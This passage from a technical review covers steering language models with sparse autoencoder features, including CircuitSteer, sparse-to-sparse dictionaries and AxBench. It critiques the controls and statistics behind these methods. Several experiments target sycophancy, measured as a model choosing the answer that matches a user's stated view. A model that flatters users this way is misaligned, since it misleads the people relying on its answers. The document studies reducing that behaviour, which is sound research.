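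Two fairly simple control groups of features would help test these explanations. One would match the selected set in number, layer and typical activation but have unrelated labels. The other would match it in the same ways and have labels on the theme, but come from outside the graph. People choosing the features should follow the same rules for each group, without knowing which features are linked. The total change to the stream should also match, because edits in perpendicular directions add up to less than edits in similar directions. Five perpendicular edits of 5 units each have a combined length of 11, compared with 23 in the example above.

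*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) included similar controls for steering within a dictionary. Standard methods score each feature by how differently it behaves on two contrasting sets of texts, then steer with the highest-scoring features. Liu and colleagues replaced some of these with lower-scoring features whose decoder directions were close to those of the best features, and weighted each neighbour by its cosine similarity. They reasoned that feature splitting may leave some useful features with low scores.

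The table shows the success rate, in percent, of steering Gemma 2 2B to produce less toxic text. The random features came from the same pool of fairly high-scoring features as the neighbours.

| How features were scored | Highest scores | Best plus random | Ten times as many | Best plus neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | 68.57 | 66.97 | 66.21 | 70.22 |
| Difference in frequency | 66.46 | 65.63 | 64.84 | 67.65 |
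| Both differences | 69.10 | 64.05 | 65.79 | 70.14 |
| Mutual information | 70.42 | 69.06 | 69.06 | 71.64 |

Neighbours beat random features by 2 to 6 points, and using ten times as many features made steering worse. This is evidence that decoder similarity can help choose features and that adding more features doesn't explain the whole benefit.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the paper's main results give different figures for what appears to be the same task, with the first method scoring 73.77% without neighbours and 73.79% with them. It is also unclear from the examples what the neighbours represent. The closest pair listed, with a cosine of 0.54, links a feature for differing perspectives in relationships to one for women's health at work. A more sensible pair, anger and profanity, has a cosine of only 0.20.

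This experiment shows that the missing control is practical, though it doesn't test links between layers. A version for flow graphs would need only a few more steering runs.

### SAE steering and its competitors

Even if the links help, SAE features may not be the best way to steer a model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler ways of changing activations. A language model rated each steered text 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the target concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

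SAEs scored well below prompting and below difference-in-means, which adds the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without a concept. Later results from Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this was partly because the features were poorly chosen and labelled. A feature labelled "baseball" will fail the benchmark if it represents something else.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that many steering failures came from choosing features by the text that activates them. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens its decoder direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list.

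The output score measures whether steering makes the listed tokens more likely. Arad and colleagues amplify the feature strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and take the listed token that now ranks highest. If its rank is $q$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{q}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is the increase in $P$ over the unsteered model. A layer 8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for hair had an output score of 0.81, and steering moderately with it produced a readable sentence about a girl's hair.

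Arad and colleagues then reran the SAE part of AxBench on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with high output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

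The filtered SAEs scored about three times as high as those in the original benchmark. They scored 1.9 times as high as the unfiltered rerun at layer 20, and only 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The rest of the improvement came from the rerun, and Arad and colleagues attribute the rerun's higher scores to different instructions or an unstable judge. The filter also drops concepts that lack a good feature, while the other methods had to handle every concept.

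*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for the dropped concepts by measuring steering scores at different levels of coverage, the share of concepts that remain. It used a language model to choose features based on descriptions of both what activates them and what steering them does. On 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this gave a combined result 30.5% better than filtering by output score and 23.2% better than no filter. Filtering by output score therefore did about 6% worse than no filter.

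Jørgensen and Hansen also got only a modest benefit from the output score. Features they chose by matching activations to human-written tags steered better than random features, even when they left out the output score and used the original Neuronpedia labels for both groups. Researchers evidently don't agree yet on the best way to select features.

This debate matters for flow graphs because they mostly extend a theme into layers where output scores are low. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and found that those in the first half of the model typically had output scores near zero. The graph of a layer 12 feature can include as many as twelve residual ancestors from this half. Most of these ancestors should be poor choices for promoting a theme, judging by the output score, yet layer 5 gave the best result in the trial on research methods.

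The two findings could both be right. The output score measures only whether a feature promotes the tokens on its own list. An early feature in a working lineage might also promote other words on the same theme by activating later features. An experimenter could test this by steering early features with low output scores, some from the graph and some from outside it with similar labels, and recording which later features activate. If the graph's features activated their predicted successors and produced more of the theme than the outside features did, the links would provide information missing from both the labels and the output scores.

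## Steering with links that also require joint activation

Laptev and colleagues match features by decoder direction without running the model, so a link can join two features that never fire together. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) links features only if they also fire on the same prompt, then steers with the links most specific to the behaviour to be suppressed. This method had an acceptable result in more settings than any competing method, but the controls leave it unclear how much the links contribute.

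### From links to steering vectors

The method compares target prompts, which show the behaviour, with contrast prompts, which don't. On a given prompt, it links a feature in one dictionary to a feature in the next if both activations are above 1.5 and the cosine between the decoder directions is above 0.10. A feature can have any number of links. Each link then gets a score:

$$S = P(\text{link} \mid \text{target}) - P(\text{link} \mid \text{contrast})$$

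Each $P$ is the share of prompts on which the link appears. Saadatinia and colleagues discard links that score 0.05 or less and keep the top 30 of the rest. Here is an invented example with 100 toxic prompts and 100 harmless ones:

| Link | Cosine | Both fire, toxic | Both fire, harmless | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to b$ | 0.30 | 42 | 7 | 0.35 | Kept, if in the top 30 |
| $a \to c$ | 0.08 | 60 | 5 | None | Cosine too low |
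| $g \to h$ | 0.70 | 95 | 93 | 0.02 | Not specific to toxic text |

A flow graph would probably include $g \to h$ and leave out the other two.

For each layer $l$, the method averages the decoder directions of the features $F_l$ that belong to at least one retained link, then adds the average to the residual stream:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{|F_l|}\sum_{i \in F_l} d_i, \qquad h_l \leftarrow h_l + \lambda v_l$$

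If a layer has two such features, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $v_l = (0.8, 0.4)$. A strength of $\lambda = -3$ adds $(-2.4, -1.2)$, whether or not either feature is active. Every layer with retained features receives such an addition.

The links affect steering only by determining which features are included in the average. A feature with ten links counts as much as a feature with one, and the vectors don't encode which feature led to which.

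Averaging does not keep the effect of $\lambda$ entirely consistent across layers with different numbers of features, although Saadatinia and colleagues say it does. The average of four perpendicular directions is half as long as a single direction, while similar directions give a longer average. A change to the link rule can therefore change the size of the edit even if $\lambda$ stays the same.

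There is some theoretical support for requiring both conditions. Suvorikova and colleagues compare the effects of removing two features on the model's output. If the effects are roughly linear, their similarity is

$$s = \rho \cdot \cos(Jd_1, Jd_2)$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the features fire together and $J$ converts a change in the activation vector into a change in the output. With $\rho = 0.8$ and a cosine of 0.5, the similarity is 0.4. It can't exceed $\rho$, so features that never fire together can't have similar effects by this measure. However, the cosine in the formula comes after $J$, which can make perpendicular directions equivalent. The result also concerns two features at the same place in a model, and two features can have similar effects without one causing the other.

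### Six layers in one hop

For Gemma 2 2B, Saadatinia and colleagues used residual stream dictionaries only at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24. A lineage therefore has at most three hops, and each hop spans six layers, with six attention blocks and six MLP blocks in between. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used layers 3, 8, 16, 24 and 29, so the hops span five or eight layers.

Balcells and colleagues warned that the organisation of the residual stream might change over several layers, and that decoder cosine would then no longer track shared meaning. A cosine cut-off of 0.10 allows for a lot of change. At that value, one direction accounts for only 1% of the other's squared length. It is also only slightly above 0.083, the cosine expected for a feature's best match by chance.

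Joint activation makes the low cut-off more reasonable. If 70 features are active at each of two layers, there are 4,900 possible pairs for a prompt instead of 268 million. If feature directions in Gemma's residual stream were random, fewer than one pair in a million would have a cosine above 0.10, so almost none of the 4,900 would pass by chance. Learned directions cluster, though, so the real rate must be higher. Counting how many jointly active pairs pass the cut-off would show whether it excludes much.

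### Toxicity, anger and sycophancy

Saadatinia and colleagues tested steering on four tasks. Two involved toxic text, one from web prompts and one from online comments. The third was to suppress anger, with joyful text as the contrast. The fourth was to reduce sycophancy, measured as the probability that the model picks the answer matching the user's stated view. Each test used 50 target prompts and 50 harmless ones.

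They reported how far the behaviour's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A result counted as valid if the score fell by at least 0.02 and the perplexity ratio was between 0.01 and 1.5. The table shows each method's best valid result, with the perplexity ratio in brackets.

| Task | CircuitSteer | Best other method |
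|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxic web prompts | 0.113 (1.32) | 0.119 (1.12), ITI |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.072 (0.93) | 0.027 (1.04), ITI |
| Gemma, anger | 0.135 (0.86) | 0.230 (1.23), ITI |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 (1.04) | None valid |
| Llama, toxic web prompts | 0.128 (0.51) | 0.125 (0.34), SAE-SSV |
| Llama, toxic comments | 0.034 (0.60) | 0.077 (0.41), ITI |
| Llama, anger | 0.091 (0.79) | 0.147 (0.37), RepE |
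| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 (1.37) | 0.356 (1.03), ITI |

ITI shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, SAE-SSV steers with SAE features at one layer, and RepE adds directions that separate two sets of texts. CircuitSteer was the only method with a valid result in all eight settings, and SAE-SSV came next with six. But in five settings another method had a larger effect than CircuitSteer, and ITI's effect on Llama sycophancy was more than twice CircuitSteer's.

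The count of eight includes toxic comments on Llama, where the one-sided 95% lower bound on the effect was −0.024. This implies a standard error of about 0.035, well above the required effect of 0.02. With that much noise, a method with no effect would reach 0.02 about 28% of the time at any one strength. Saadatinia and colleagues also chose the best strength for each method using the same results they report, which gives every method several chances to reach 0.02. The other seven effects were significant, though the lower bound for toxic comments on Gemma was only 0.004. The tests don't correct for choosing the best strength.

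Another test used the toxic web prompts on Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model with TopK dictionaries, with the same link settings. Multi-layer CAA, one of the comparison methods, applies difference-in-means steering at several layers.

| Strength $\lambda$ | CircuitSteer | Multi-layer CAA | Single-layer CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.451 | 0.417 | 0.209 |
| −3 | 0.419 | 0.383 | 0.197 |
| −2 | 0.344 | 0.301 | 0.162 |
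| −1 | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.122 |

CircuitSteer's perplexity ratio stayed between 0.90 and 1.01, so the method works on a larger model. Its lead over multi-layer CAA is at most 0.043, about equal to the standard error in the toxicity tests on the smaller models. Without perplexity ratios for CAA, it is also unclear which method preserved fluency better.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Saadatinia and colleagues tested four variants of the method at a fixed strength of −3 for Gemma and −1.5 for Llama. Dashes mark perplexity ratios outside the allowed range.

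| Variant | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, toxicity | Gemma, sycophancy | Llama, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 (1.06) | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.054 (1.04) | 0.128 (1.49) |
| No cosine rule | 0.088 (0.97) | 0.073 (0.11) | — | 0.093 (1.34) |
| Only opposed directions | 0.046 (0.96) | 0.024 (1.04) | — | 0.043 (1.25) |
| Random features | 0.062 (1.01) | — | — | — |
| Single layer | 0.057 (0.94) | 0.090 (0.12) | — | 0.193 (1.04) |

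On Gemma toxicity, dropping the cosine rule gave a slightly larger effect and slightly lower perplexity. The difference is too small to mean much, since the standard error of each effect is about 0.04. In a separate test, the full method scored 0.086 on the same task at the same strength. Replacing the trained SAE with a random projection still gave 83% of the full method's effect, so this task provides little evidence on whether the features matter, let alone the links.

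The sycophancy scores are much less noisy, with a standard error of roughly 0.009 for Llama. On that model, steering a single layer reduced sycophancy by 0.193, compared with 0.128 for the full method. The gap is about five standard errors if both results are equally noisy. Single-layer steering also left perplexity almost unchanged, while the full method was just within the upper limit. Even at its best strength, the full method reduced sycophancy by only 0.156. The paper's text describes the full method as the only variant that meaningfully reduced sycophancy while preserving fluency, but its table contradicts this.

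Other work has also found that steering more layers doesn't always help. According to *First-Order Steering* (2026), the benefit of steering every layer depends on the model. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) found that steering several layers worked better for features built into a specially designed model, but steering a single layer gave a better balance of concept and fluency for SAEs trained afterwards.

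The Gemma sycophancy result is the strongest evidence for the cosine rule, because only the full method had an acceptable perplexity. The Llama sycophancy result also gives some support, because the effect fell from 0.128 to 0.093 without the rule. But perplexity fell too, so the variant without the rule may just have made a smaller edit. Testing each variant at only one strength can't separate the effect of the chosen directions from the effect of the averaged vectors' length. Testing several strengths, or rescaling the vectors to equal length, would separate the two effects.

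In three of the four columns, the variant that kept only links between opposed directions did worst among those with trained features. Opposed edits partly cancel in the residual stream, which can explain this result without any special role for links. For example, two edits of 3 units each, with a cosine of −0.5 between them, add up to an edit of only 3 units.

### Joint activation without similar directions

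In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had already steered Gemma 2 2B with links made without using decoder directions. They took the five most active features at each token of a prompt and linked features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected group of the remaining features as a module.

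Some modules represented a concept, such as China, and others a relation, such as a country's capital. To steer the model, Deng and colleagues ablated the module for the concept in the question and amplified the module for a different concept. For example, ablating the China module and amplifying the Nigeria module changed the capital the model named from Beijing to Abuja. Replacing the concept succeeded in 96% of cases for facts about countries, 75% for translations and 48% for changes to verbs.

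This shows that researchers can find useful features at many layers without checking whether the directions match, but it is weaker evidence that the links trace a computation. A prompt has only a few dozen tokens, and two features that each fire only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent. The method may therefore work mainly by collecting features that fire on the same word. Joint activation wasn't the only filter, though, because Deng and colleagues also chose modules partly by how ablating them changed the output.

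### Difference-of-means vectors at the same layers

Saadatinia and colleagues applied CAA at the same layers as CircuitSteer to check whether CircuitSteer benefits merely from steering more layers. They increased the number of layers from one to four, using toxic web prompts and a strength of −3.

| Layers steered | CircuitSteer, Gemma | CAA, Gemma | CircuitSteer, Llama | CAA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
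| 1 | 0.040 (0.75) | 0.101 (1.31) | 0.082 (0.06) | 0.100 (0.29) |
| 2 | 0.055 (0.84) | 0.101 (2.67) | 0.087 (0.07) | 0.100 (0.62) |
| 3 | 0.071 (0.97) | 0.101 (3.83) | 0.095 (0.08) | 0.100 (0.70) |
| 4 | 0.086 (0.92) | 0.101 (6.37) | 0.099 (0.10) | 0.100 (0.72) |

In Gemma, CAA's perplexity rose sharply while its effect stayed at exactly 0.101. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that extra layers help only when the directions are aligned. But the unchanged effect suggests that one layer had already removed nearly all the toxicity, so more layers could only harm the text. In Llama, the two methods had almost the same effect, and CAA's perplexity was closer to normal.

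The vectors probably also differed in length. A CircuitSteer vector is an average of directions of length 1, so it can't be longer than 1. A CAA vector is a difference of mean activations, which normally isn't rescaled and may be much longer. The same $\lambda$ could then produce a much larger edit for CAA.

A wider test on Gemma, which used seven strengths from −4 to 2, including zero, has the same problem. On toxic web prompts, CAA's largest valid effect was 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's 0.113, but only two of CAA's seven strengths kept perplexity in range, while all seven of CircuitSteer's did. On sycophancy, CAA was in range only at zero, where it does nothing, though untested strengths such as −0.1 might have worked. The test does show that CircuitSteer is easier to tune on this scale, which has some practical value.

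It is also doubtful that CAA's vectors were misaligned. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, measured the cosines between such vectors at layers 13 to 19 of two 8-billion-parameter models. They averaged 0.65 for Llama and 0.61 for Aya, far above CircuitSteer's cut-off of 0.10. Vectors six layers apart in Gemma may be less similar, but their cosines can be computed directly from the vectors without a new experiment.

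Nelwan and Wicaksono's results also give some reason to doubt that aligned edits reinforce each other. In Llama, the more parallel two layers' vectors were, the smaller their combined effect was compared with the sum of their separate effects, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. They call such layers substitutes. In Aya, the correlation was close to zero. In both models, the interaction was tiny compared with each layer's own effect, so alignment added little. Their tests measured answers to yes-or-no questions about personality traits, so alignment could still matter for the fluency of longer text.

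### Links that change while the vectors stay the same

Saadatinia and colleagues drew two samples of prompts for Gemma and rebuilt the links from each. The overlap is the number of links found in both samples divided by the number found in at least one.

| Measure | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of links | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Effect on behaviour | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

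With 30 links in each sample, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 22 links appear in both samples and 8 are unique to each. The vectors changed much less, partly because averaging hides changes in individual features. A feature can also lose one link and stay in the average because it has another. In a separate run, the top 30 links contained only 33 different features, so many features must have had several links.

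This stability is reassuring for steering, but it makes individual links hard to interpret. If different sets of links produce nearly the same vector, successful steering can't show which set is right.

The choice of contrast prompts mattered more. With random web text as the contrast for toxicity, the overlap with the original links fell to 0.07 and the effect fell from 0.167 to 0.118, though the vectors still had a cosine of 0.60. For sycophancy, a new set of contrast prompts from the same source reduced the effect from 0.070 to 0.014, and contrast prompts from ordinary text, without the multiple-choice format, eliminated it. The score can reflect any difference between the two sets of prompts, so the sets need to differ in the behaviour and little else.

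A useful control would select features without using links. At each layer, it would pick the features whose firing rates differ most between target and contrast prompts, use as many features as CircuitSteer, and rescale their average to the same length. The variant without the cosine rule is close to this control, but it still requires each feature to fire together with a feature in the next or previous dictionary. If the control steered equally well, the links would be unnecessary.

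### The very low perplexity ratios on Llama

CircuitSteer's perplexity ratio for toxic web prompts on Llama was 0.51 in the main results, 0.12 in the test of ingredients and as low as 0.06 in the test of layer counts. If the unsteered text had a perplexity of 20, a ratio of 0.12 would mean the steered text had a perplexity of 2.4, as if the model were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens at each step.

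Text that predictable is often repetitive. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and a language model's ratings of fluency, because both fluent text and endless repetition can have low perplexity. The share of different words in a text tracked the ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.81. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, found that milder steering lowered perplexity by making the text more generic, without collapsing it into repetition, but the perplexity ratios in those cases were between 0.72 and 0.90. In another of Pletenev's settings, the ratio was an ordinary 1.15 even though one text in ten had collapsed into repetition.

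The lower limit of 0.01 excludes almost no texts. Perplexity can't be less than 1, so the ratio can fall below 0.01 only if the unsteered perplexity is above 100. If the unsteered perplexity is 20, the ratio is at least 0.05, and even a text that just repeats one word would pass.

A more benign explanation is that a few incoherent unsteered texts inflated the baseline, which could have happened if Saadatinia and colleagues averaged perplexity across texts. For example, if nine unsteered texts have a perplexity of 15 and one has 1,000, steering that brings all ten to 15 gives a ratio of 0.13 without any repetition. Saadatinia and colleagues use medians in some of their other tests to avoid this problem.

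A language model judge rated CircuitSteer's texts as more fluent than CAA's at comparable reductions in toxicity, on both Gemma and Llama. This makes widespread collapse less likely, but counting repeated phrases in the Llama texts would test for it more directly.

### Candidate links and tested links

Saadatinia and colleagues call joint activation and similar directions "candidate indicators" of causal influence. They say their evidence of causation comes from the tests of the steering vectors, not from any individual link. Those tests show that adding the vectors changes what the model writes, but not that a feature at layer 6 helps activate its successor at layer 12.

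The link rule may also miss many real causes. In Pythia-160M, Droste and colleagues found 38,125 cases in which an earlier residual feature and an MLP feature fired together and removing the MLP feature strongly changed a later residual feature. In 62% of these cases, the later feature had a cosine below 0.4 with both of the others, and its cosine with the earlier residual feature was often close to zero. Still, when the MLP feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the later feature, removing it had a strong effect 70% of the time, compared with 14.5% across all the combinations tested. Direct subtraction probably explains part of that difference.

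CircuitSteer's weakest links, with cosines near 0.10, would suit an ablation test. At cosines that low, if removing the earlier feature caused a large drop in the later one, the drop would have to come mostly through the attention and MLP blocks in between. An experimenter could compare the retained links with pairs that fire together equally often but fail the cosine rule. If the indirect effect were larger for the retained links, that would be evidence that similar directions help identify causes that joint activation alone does not.

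## Training dictionaries so that one layer's features predict the next layer's

Flow graphs and CircuitSteer look for links between separately trained dictionaries, so a link can fail just because two dictionaries divided up the same information differently. Kaneko and colleagues instead train the dictionaries to correspond. In their method, sparse-to-sparse learning (S2S), each layer's active features have to predict which features will be active at the next layer and how strongly. S2S features line up across layers much better than those of ordinary SAEs, but the published tests don't include ablating a feature to check whether its linked successor responds.

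### How the training works

An ordinary SAE rebuilds the vector it reads. An S2S dictionary reads the residual vector $h_t$ that enters layer $t$ and predicts the vector $h_{t+1}$ that leaves it:

$$z_t = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)} h_t + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\right), \qquad \hat{h}_{t+1} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} z_t + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$$

A feature's encoder direction describes the layer's input, and its decoder direction describes the output. The dictionary takes input from only one token position, so it has no access to the information that attention will bring in from other tokens.

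Training has two phases, which use the same billion tokens:

1. With 64 active features per token, each dictionary learns to minimise the squared error between $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ and $h_{t+1}$. The last dictionary instead learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.
2. With only 32 active features, training starts again at the last layer and works back to the first. Each dictionary passes its prediction through the next layer's encoder, which stays fixed, and learns to match the features that the real vector activates.

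The loss in the second phase is

$$\left\| \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)} \hat{h}_{t+1} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\right) - z_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

This loss penalises small errors that change which features are active. Suppose the next layer keeps its two strongest features, and the real vector gives three features scores of 3, 2 and 1.9. A slightly wrong prediction gives them 3, 1.9 and 2. The two vectors may be almost identical, but the feature activations are $(3, 2, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 2)$, so the loss is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$.

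Training backwards, from the last layer to the first, gives each dictionary a finished target that is linked to the model's output. The order matters. On GPT-2 Large, one of the steering scores described below was 0.498 with backward training, 0.400 with forward training and 0.360 with a random order. The whole procedure takes fairly little compute. For Gemma 2 2B it took 12.3 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 8.2 hours for ordinary SAEs.

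### Coupling instead of cosine

Kaneko and colleagues link features with a coupling matrix, the product of the next layer's encoder and this layer's decoder:

$$M^{(t)} = W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)} W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}, \qquad M_{ji}^{(t)} = e_j \cdot d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ at layer $t$, and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$ at layer $t+1$. $M_{ji}$ is how much one unit of feature $i$ changes the score of feature $j$. It has the same form as the product $w \cdot v$ that determined the direct effect of an ablation in Laptev and colleagues' experiment.

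Two features can have a decoder cosine high enough for a link but a coupling of zero. In an earlier example, two features had the decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the first had the encoder $(1, -0.75)$ so that the second would not activate it. If a feature one layer earlier writes along $(0.6, 0.8)$, its decoder cosine with the first feature is 0.6, which is enough for a residual link in a flow graph, but its coupling is $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$.

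Coupling can also reveal a link between features that look unrelated. In an earlier example, an MLP neuron reads $(1, 0, 0)$ and writes half as much along $(0, 1, 0)$, and a flow graph would miss this link. An S2S decoder has to predict the layer's output, so it should learn both directions, which gives $(0.89, 0.45, 0)$ when scaled to length 1. The feature's coupling with a successor that detects $(0, 1, 0)$ is then 0.45.

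The matrix leaves out the biases and the TopK rule, so a large entry may link features that are never active together. Kaneko and colleagues also rank successors by absolute value, so a feature's strongest successor could be one that it suppresses. A flow graph would discard such a successor.

### Results on eight models

Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with seven other methods on eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B. They divided each feature's couplings by their total absolute size and added the shares of its five strongest successors. They also tested steering and ablation. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large. Among the alternatives in the table, end-to-end SAEs learn features that preserve the model's output, and this section explains the other two later.

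| Method | Share of five strongest links | Sentiment shift | Truthfulness gain | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.231 | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.089 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 0.174 | 0.432 | 0.191 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.170 | 0.391 | 0.161 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.178 | 0.412 | 0.175 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 0.197 | 0.498 | 0.229 |

S2S had the most concentrated couplings on all eight models, partly because its training rewards features that predict the next layer's features. The extra training alone doesn't explain the concentration. When Kaneko and colleagues repeated the second phase with the ordinary target $h_{t+1}$, the share of the five strongest links was only 0.314.

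For steering, they computed how much more active each feature was on text with the desired quality than on text without it, and added that difference to the feature activations at every layer. They tuned the methods so that each changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. The comparison between CircuitSteer and difference-of-means vectors lacked this control. S2S came first in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task; end-to-end SAEs did slightly better on sentiment with Pythia-160M. The lead of S2S over every other method was statistically significant in 12 combinations.

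The truthfulness gains are surprisingly large for a model as old and small as GPT-2 Large. The score is the improvement in accuracy on 163 multiple-choice questions, so 0.498 would mean about 81 more correct answers. Someone should replicate the result before relying on the size of the effect.

Neither the steering test nor the ablation test uses the links. The steering vector comes from average activations, so it would be the same without the coupling matrix. The ablation test removes the strongest active features at one layer and measures the change in the model's output. Removing S2S features had a larger effect (0.229) than removing other active features of similar strength (0.151). This shows that S2S features matter to the output, but not that a feature affects the particular successor it couples to.

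### Chains in GPT-2 Large

S2S has its own version of a lineage, built by following the strongest coupling from each layer to the next. One lineage runs from layer 14 to layer 17 and starts with a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance" and "highly recommended". Its three links account for 31%, 29% and 27% of their features' total coupling.

Other chains split, merge or weaken. A feature for speech splits into one successor for what someone said (22%) and another for who said it (18%). Two features for attributing statements merge into one successor, with shares of 19% and 21%. A feature for local syntax gradually loses its successor, as the share of its strongest link falls from 17% to 7%.

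Kaneko and colleagues also checked whether linked features mean the same thing. For each method, they sampled 50 features at layer 17, paired each with its strongest successor, and used a language model to describe both features from text that activates them. A second model, which wasn't told the method, classified the two descriptions as the same concept for 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random S2S pairs.

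The gap between 72% and 48% is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.024$), but with only 50 pairs in each group, its size is uncertain. Random pairs are also an easy baseline to beat. Comparing each feature with its second- or tenth-strongest successor would show whether the strongest link is a better match or many nearby features would do as well.

The check covers a single hop. Over 20 chains, the strongest link's average share of the coupling was as follows:

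| Method | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2S | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.0044 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0006 |

The last column is the product of the four averages, not a published result. A single S2S path carries about 0.4% of the coupling after four hops, seven times as much as an end-to-end SAE path. Most of what a feature passes on still goes through other links.

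Although the product is 0.4%, the first feature may supply more than that of the last one's activation. Several paths can lead to the same final feature, and the shares count successors that may be inactive on a given text. If only three of a feature's successors are active, with shares of 0.28, 0.05 and 0.02, the strongest link accounts for 80% of the coupling to active successors. Positive and negative couplings can also cancel, which absolute values don't show.

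The published shares are hard to explain. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 dimensions, so each S2S dictionary has 20,480 features. If encoders had similar lengths and mostly unrelated directions, the small accidental couplings with these features would add up to about 457 times the coupling of a perfect successor. The strongest link would then have a share of about 0.2%, far below the published 28%.

A few very long encoders probably don't dominate the totals, because the same few features would then be the strongest successors of every feature, which the concept check makes unlikely. The calculation may have left out small couplings, although the published formula includes them. Until someone resolves this, the shares are better for comparing methods than for estimating how much of a concept a chain carries.

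### How much comes from persistence alone

Neighbouring residual vectors are similar, so there would be some correspondence between layers whatever the dictionaries had learned. Kaneko and colleagues measured this with an identity control, which uses $h_t$ unchanged as the prediction of $h_{t+1}$. They also trained an unconstrained control that maps one layer's features to the next layer's without passing through a residual vector.

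The table shows averages over all eight models. $R^2$ measures how well one layer's feature scores, before the TopK rule, predict the next layer's scores on new text, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The output error is the KL divergence between the model's normal output probabilities and those it produces from the predicted vector, so lower is better.

| Method | Share of five strongest links | $R^2$ | Output error |
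|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Undefined | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Unconstrained map | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| S2S | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

Identity, which involves no learning, reaches more than half of S2S's $R^2$. Ordinary SAEs average about 0.31 on the same measure, so their features seem to predict the next layer no better than persistence does. This is a reason to doubt that a high match rate in flow graphs built from such SAEs reveals much about what a layer computes.

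The unconstrained map has the sharpest links, yet it predicts activations no better than the identity map. Training it can concentrate the weights between features without making the features correspond. Sharp links are therefore poor evidence of a good lineage unless the activations also agree.

Another way to deal with persistence is to remove it before training. *ReSAE* (2026) fits the best linear prediction of a later layer's vector from an earlier one, plus a constant, and trains the later SAE only on the difference:

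$$r_{t+1} = h_{t+1} - (A\,h_t + c)$$

If a direction passes through a layer unchanged, the prediction accounts for it and $r_{t+1}$ has no component along it. Such dictionaries should therefore mainly describe what is new at each layer, much like the "newborn" features in a flow graph. However, the prediction also accounts for anything the layer computes linearly, so a new feature that is a linear mixture of old ones would also be missing from $r_{t+1}$.

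S2S clearly beats the identity control, which supports the claim that it learns more than persistence. But $R^2$ measures only correlation, and Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete causal traces of one concept changing through the layers. A good first test would be to ablate the layer 14 feature for positive evaluations and compare the change in its successors at layers 15 to 17 with the change in other equally active features.

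### One feature for many layers

If one feature could represent a concept at every layer, there would be no chain to build. A crosscoder does this by reading several layers at once and giving each feature a separate decoder direction for each of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, write the basic version as

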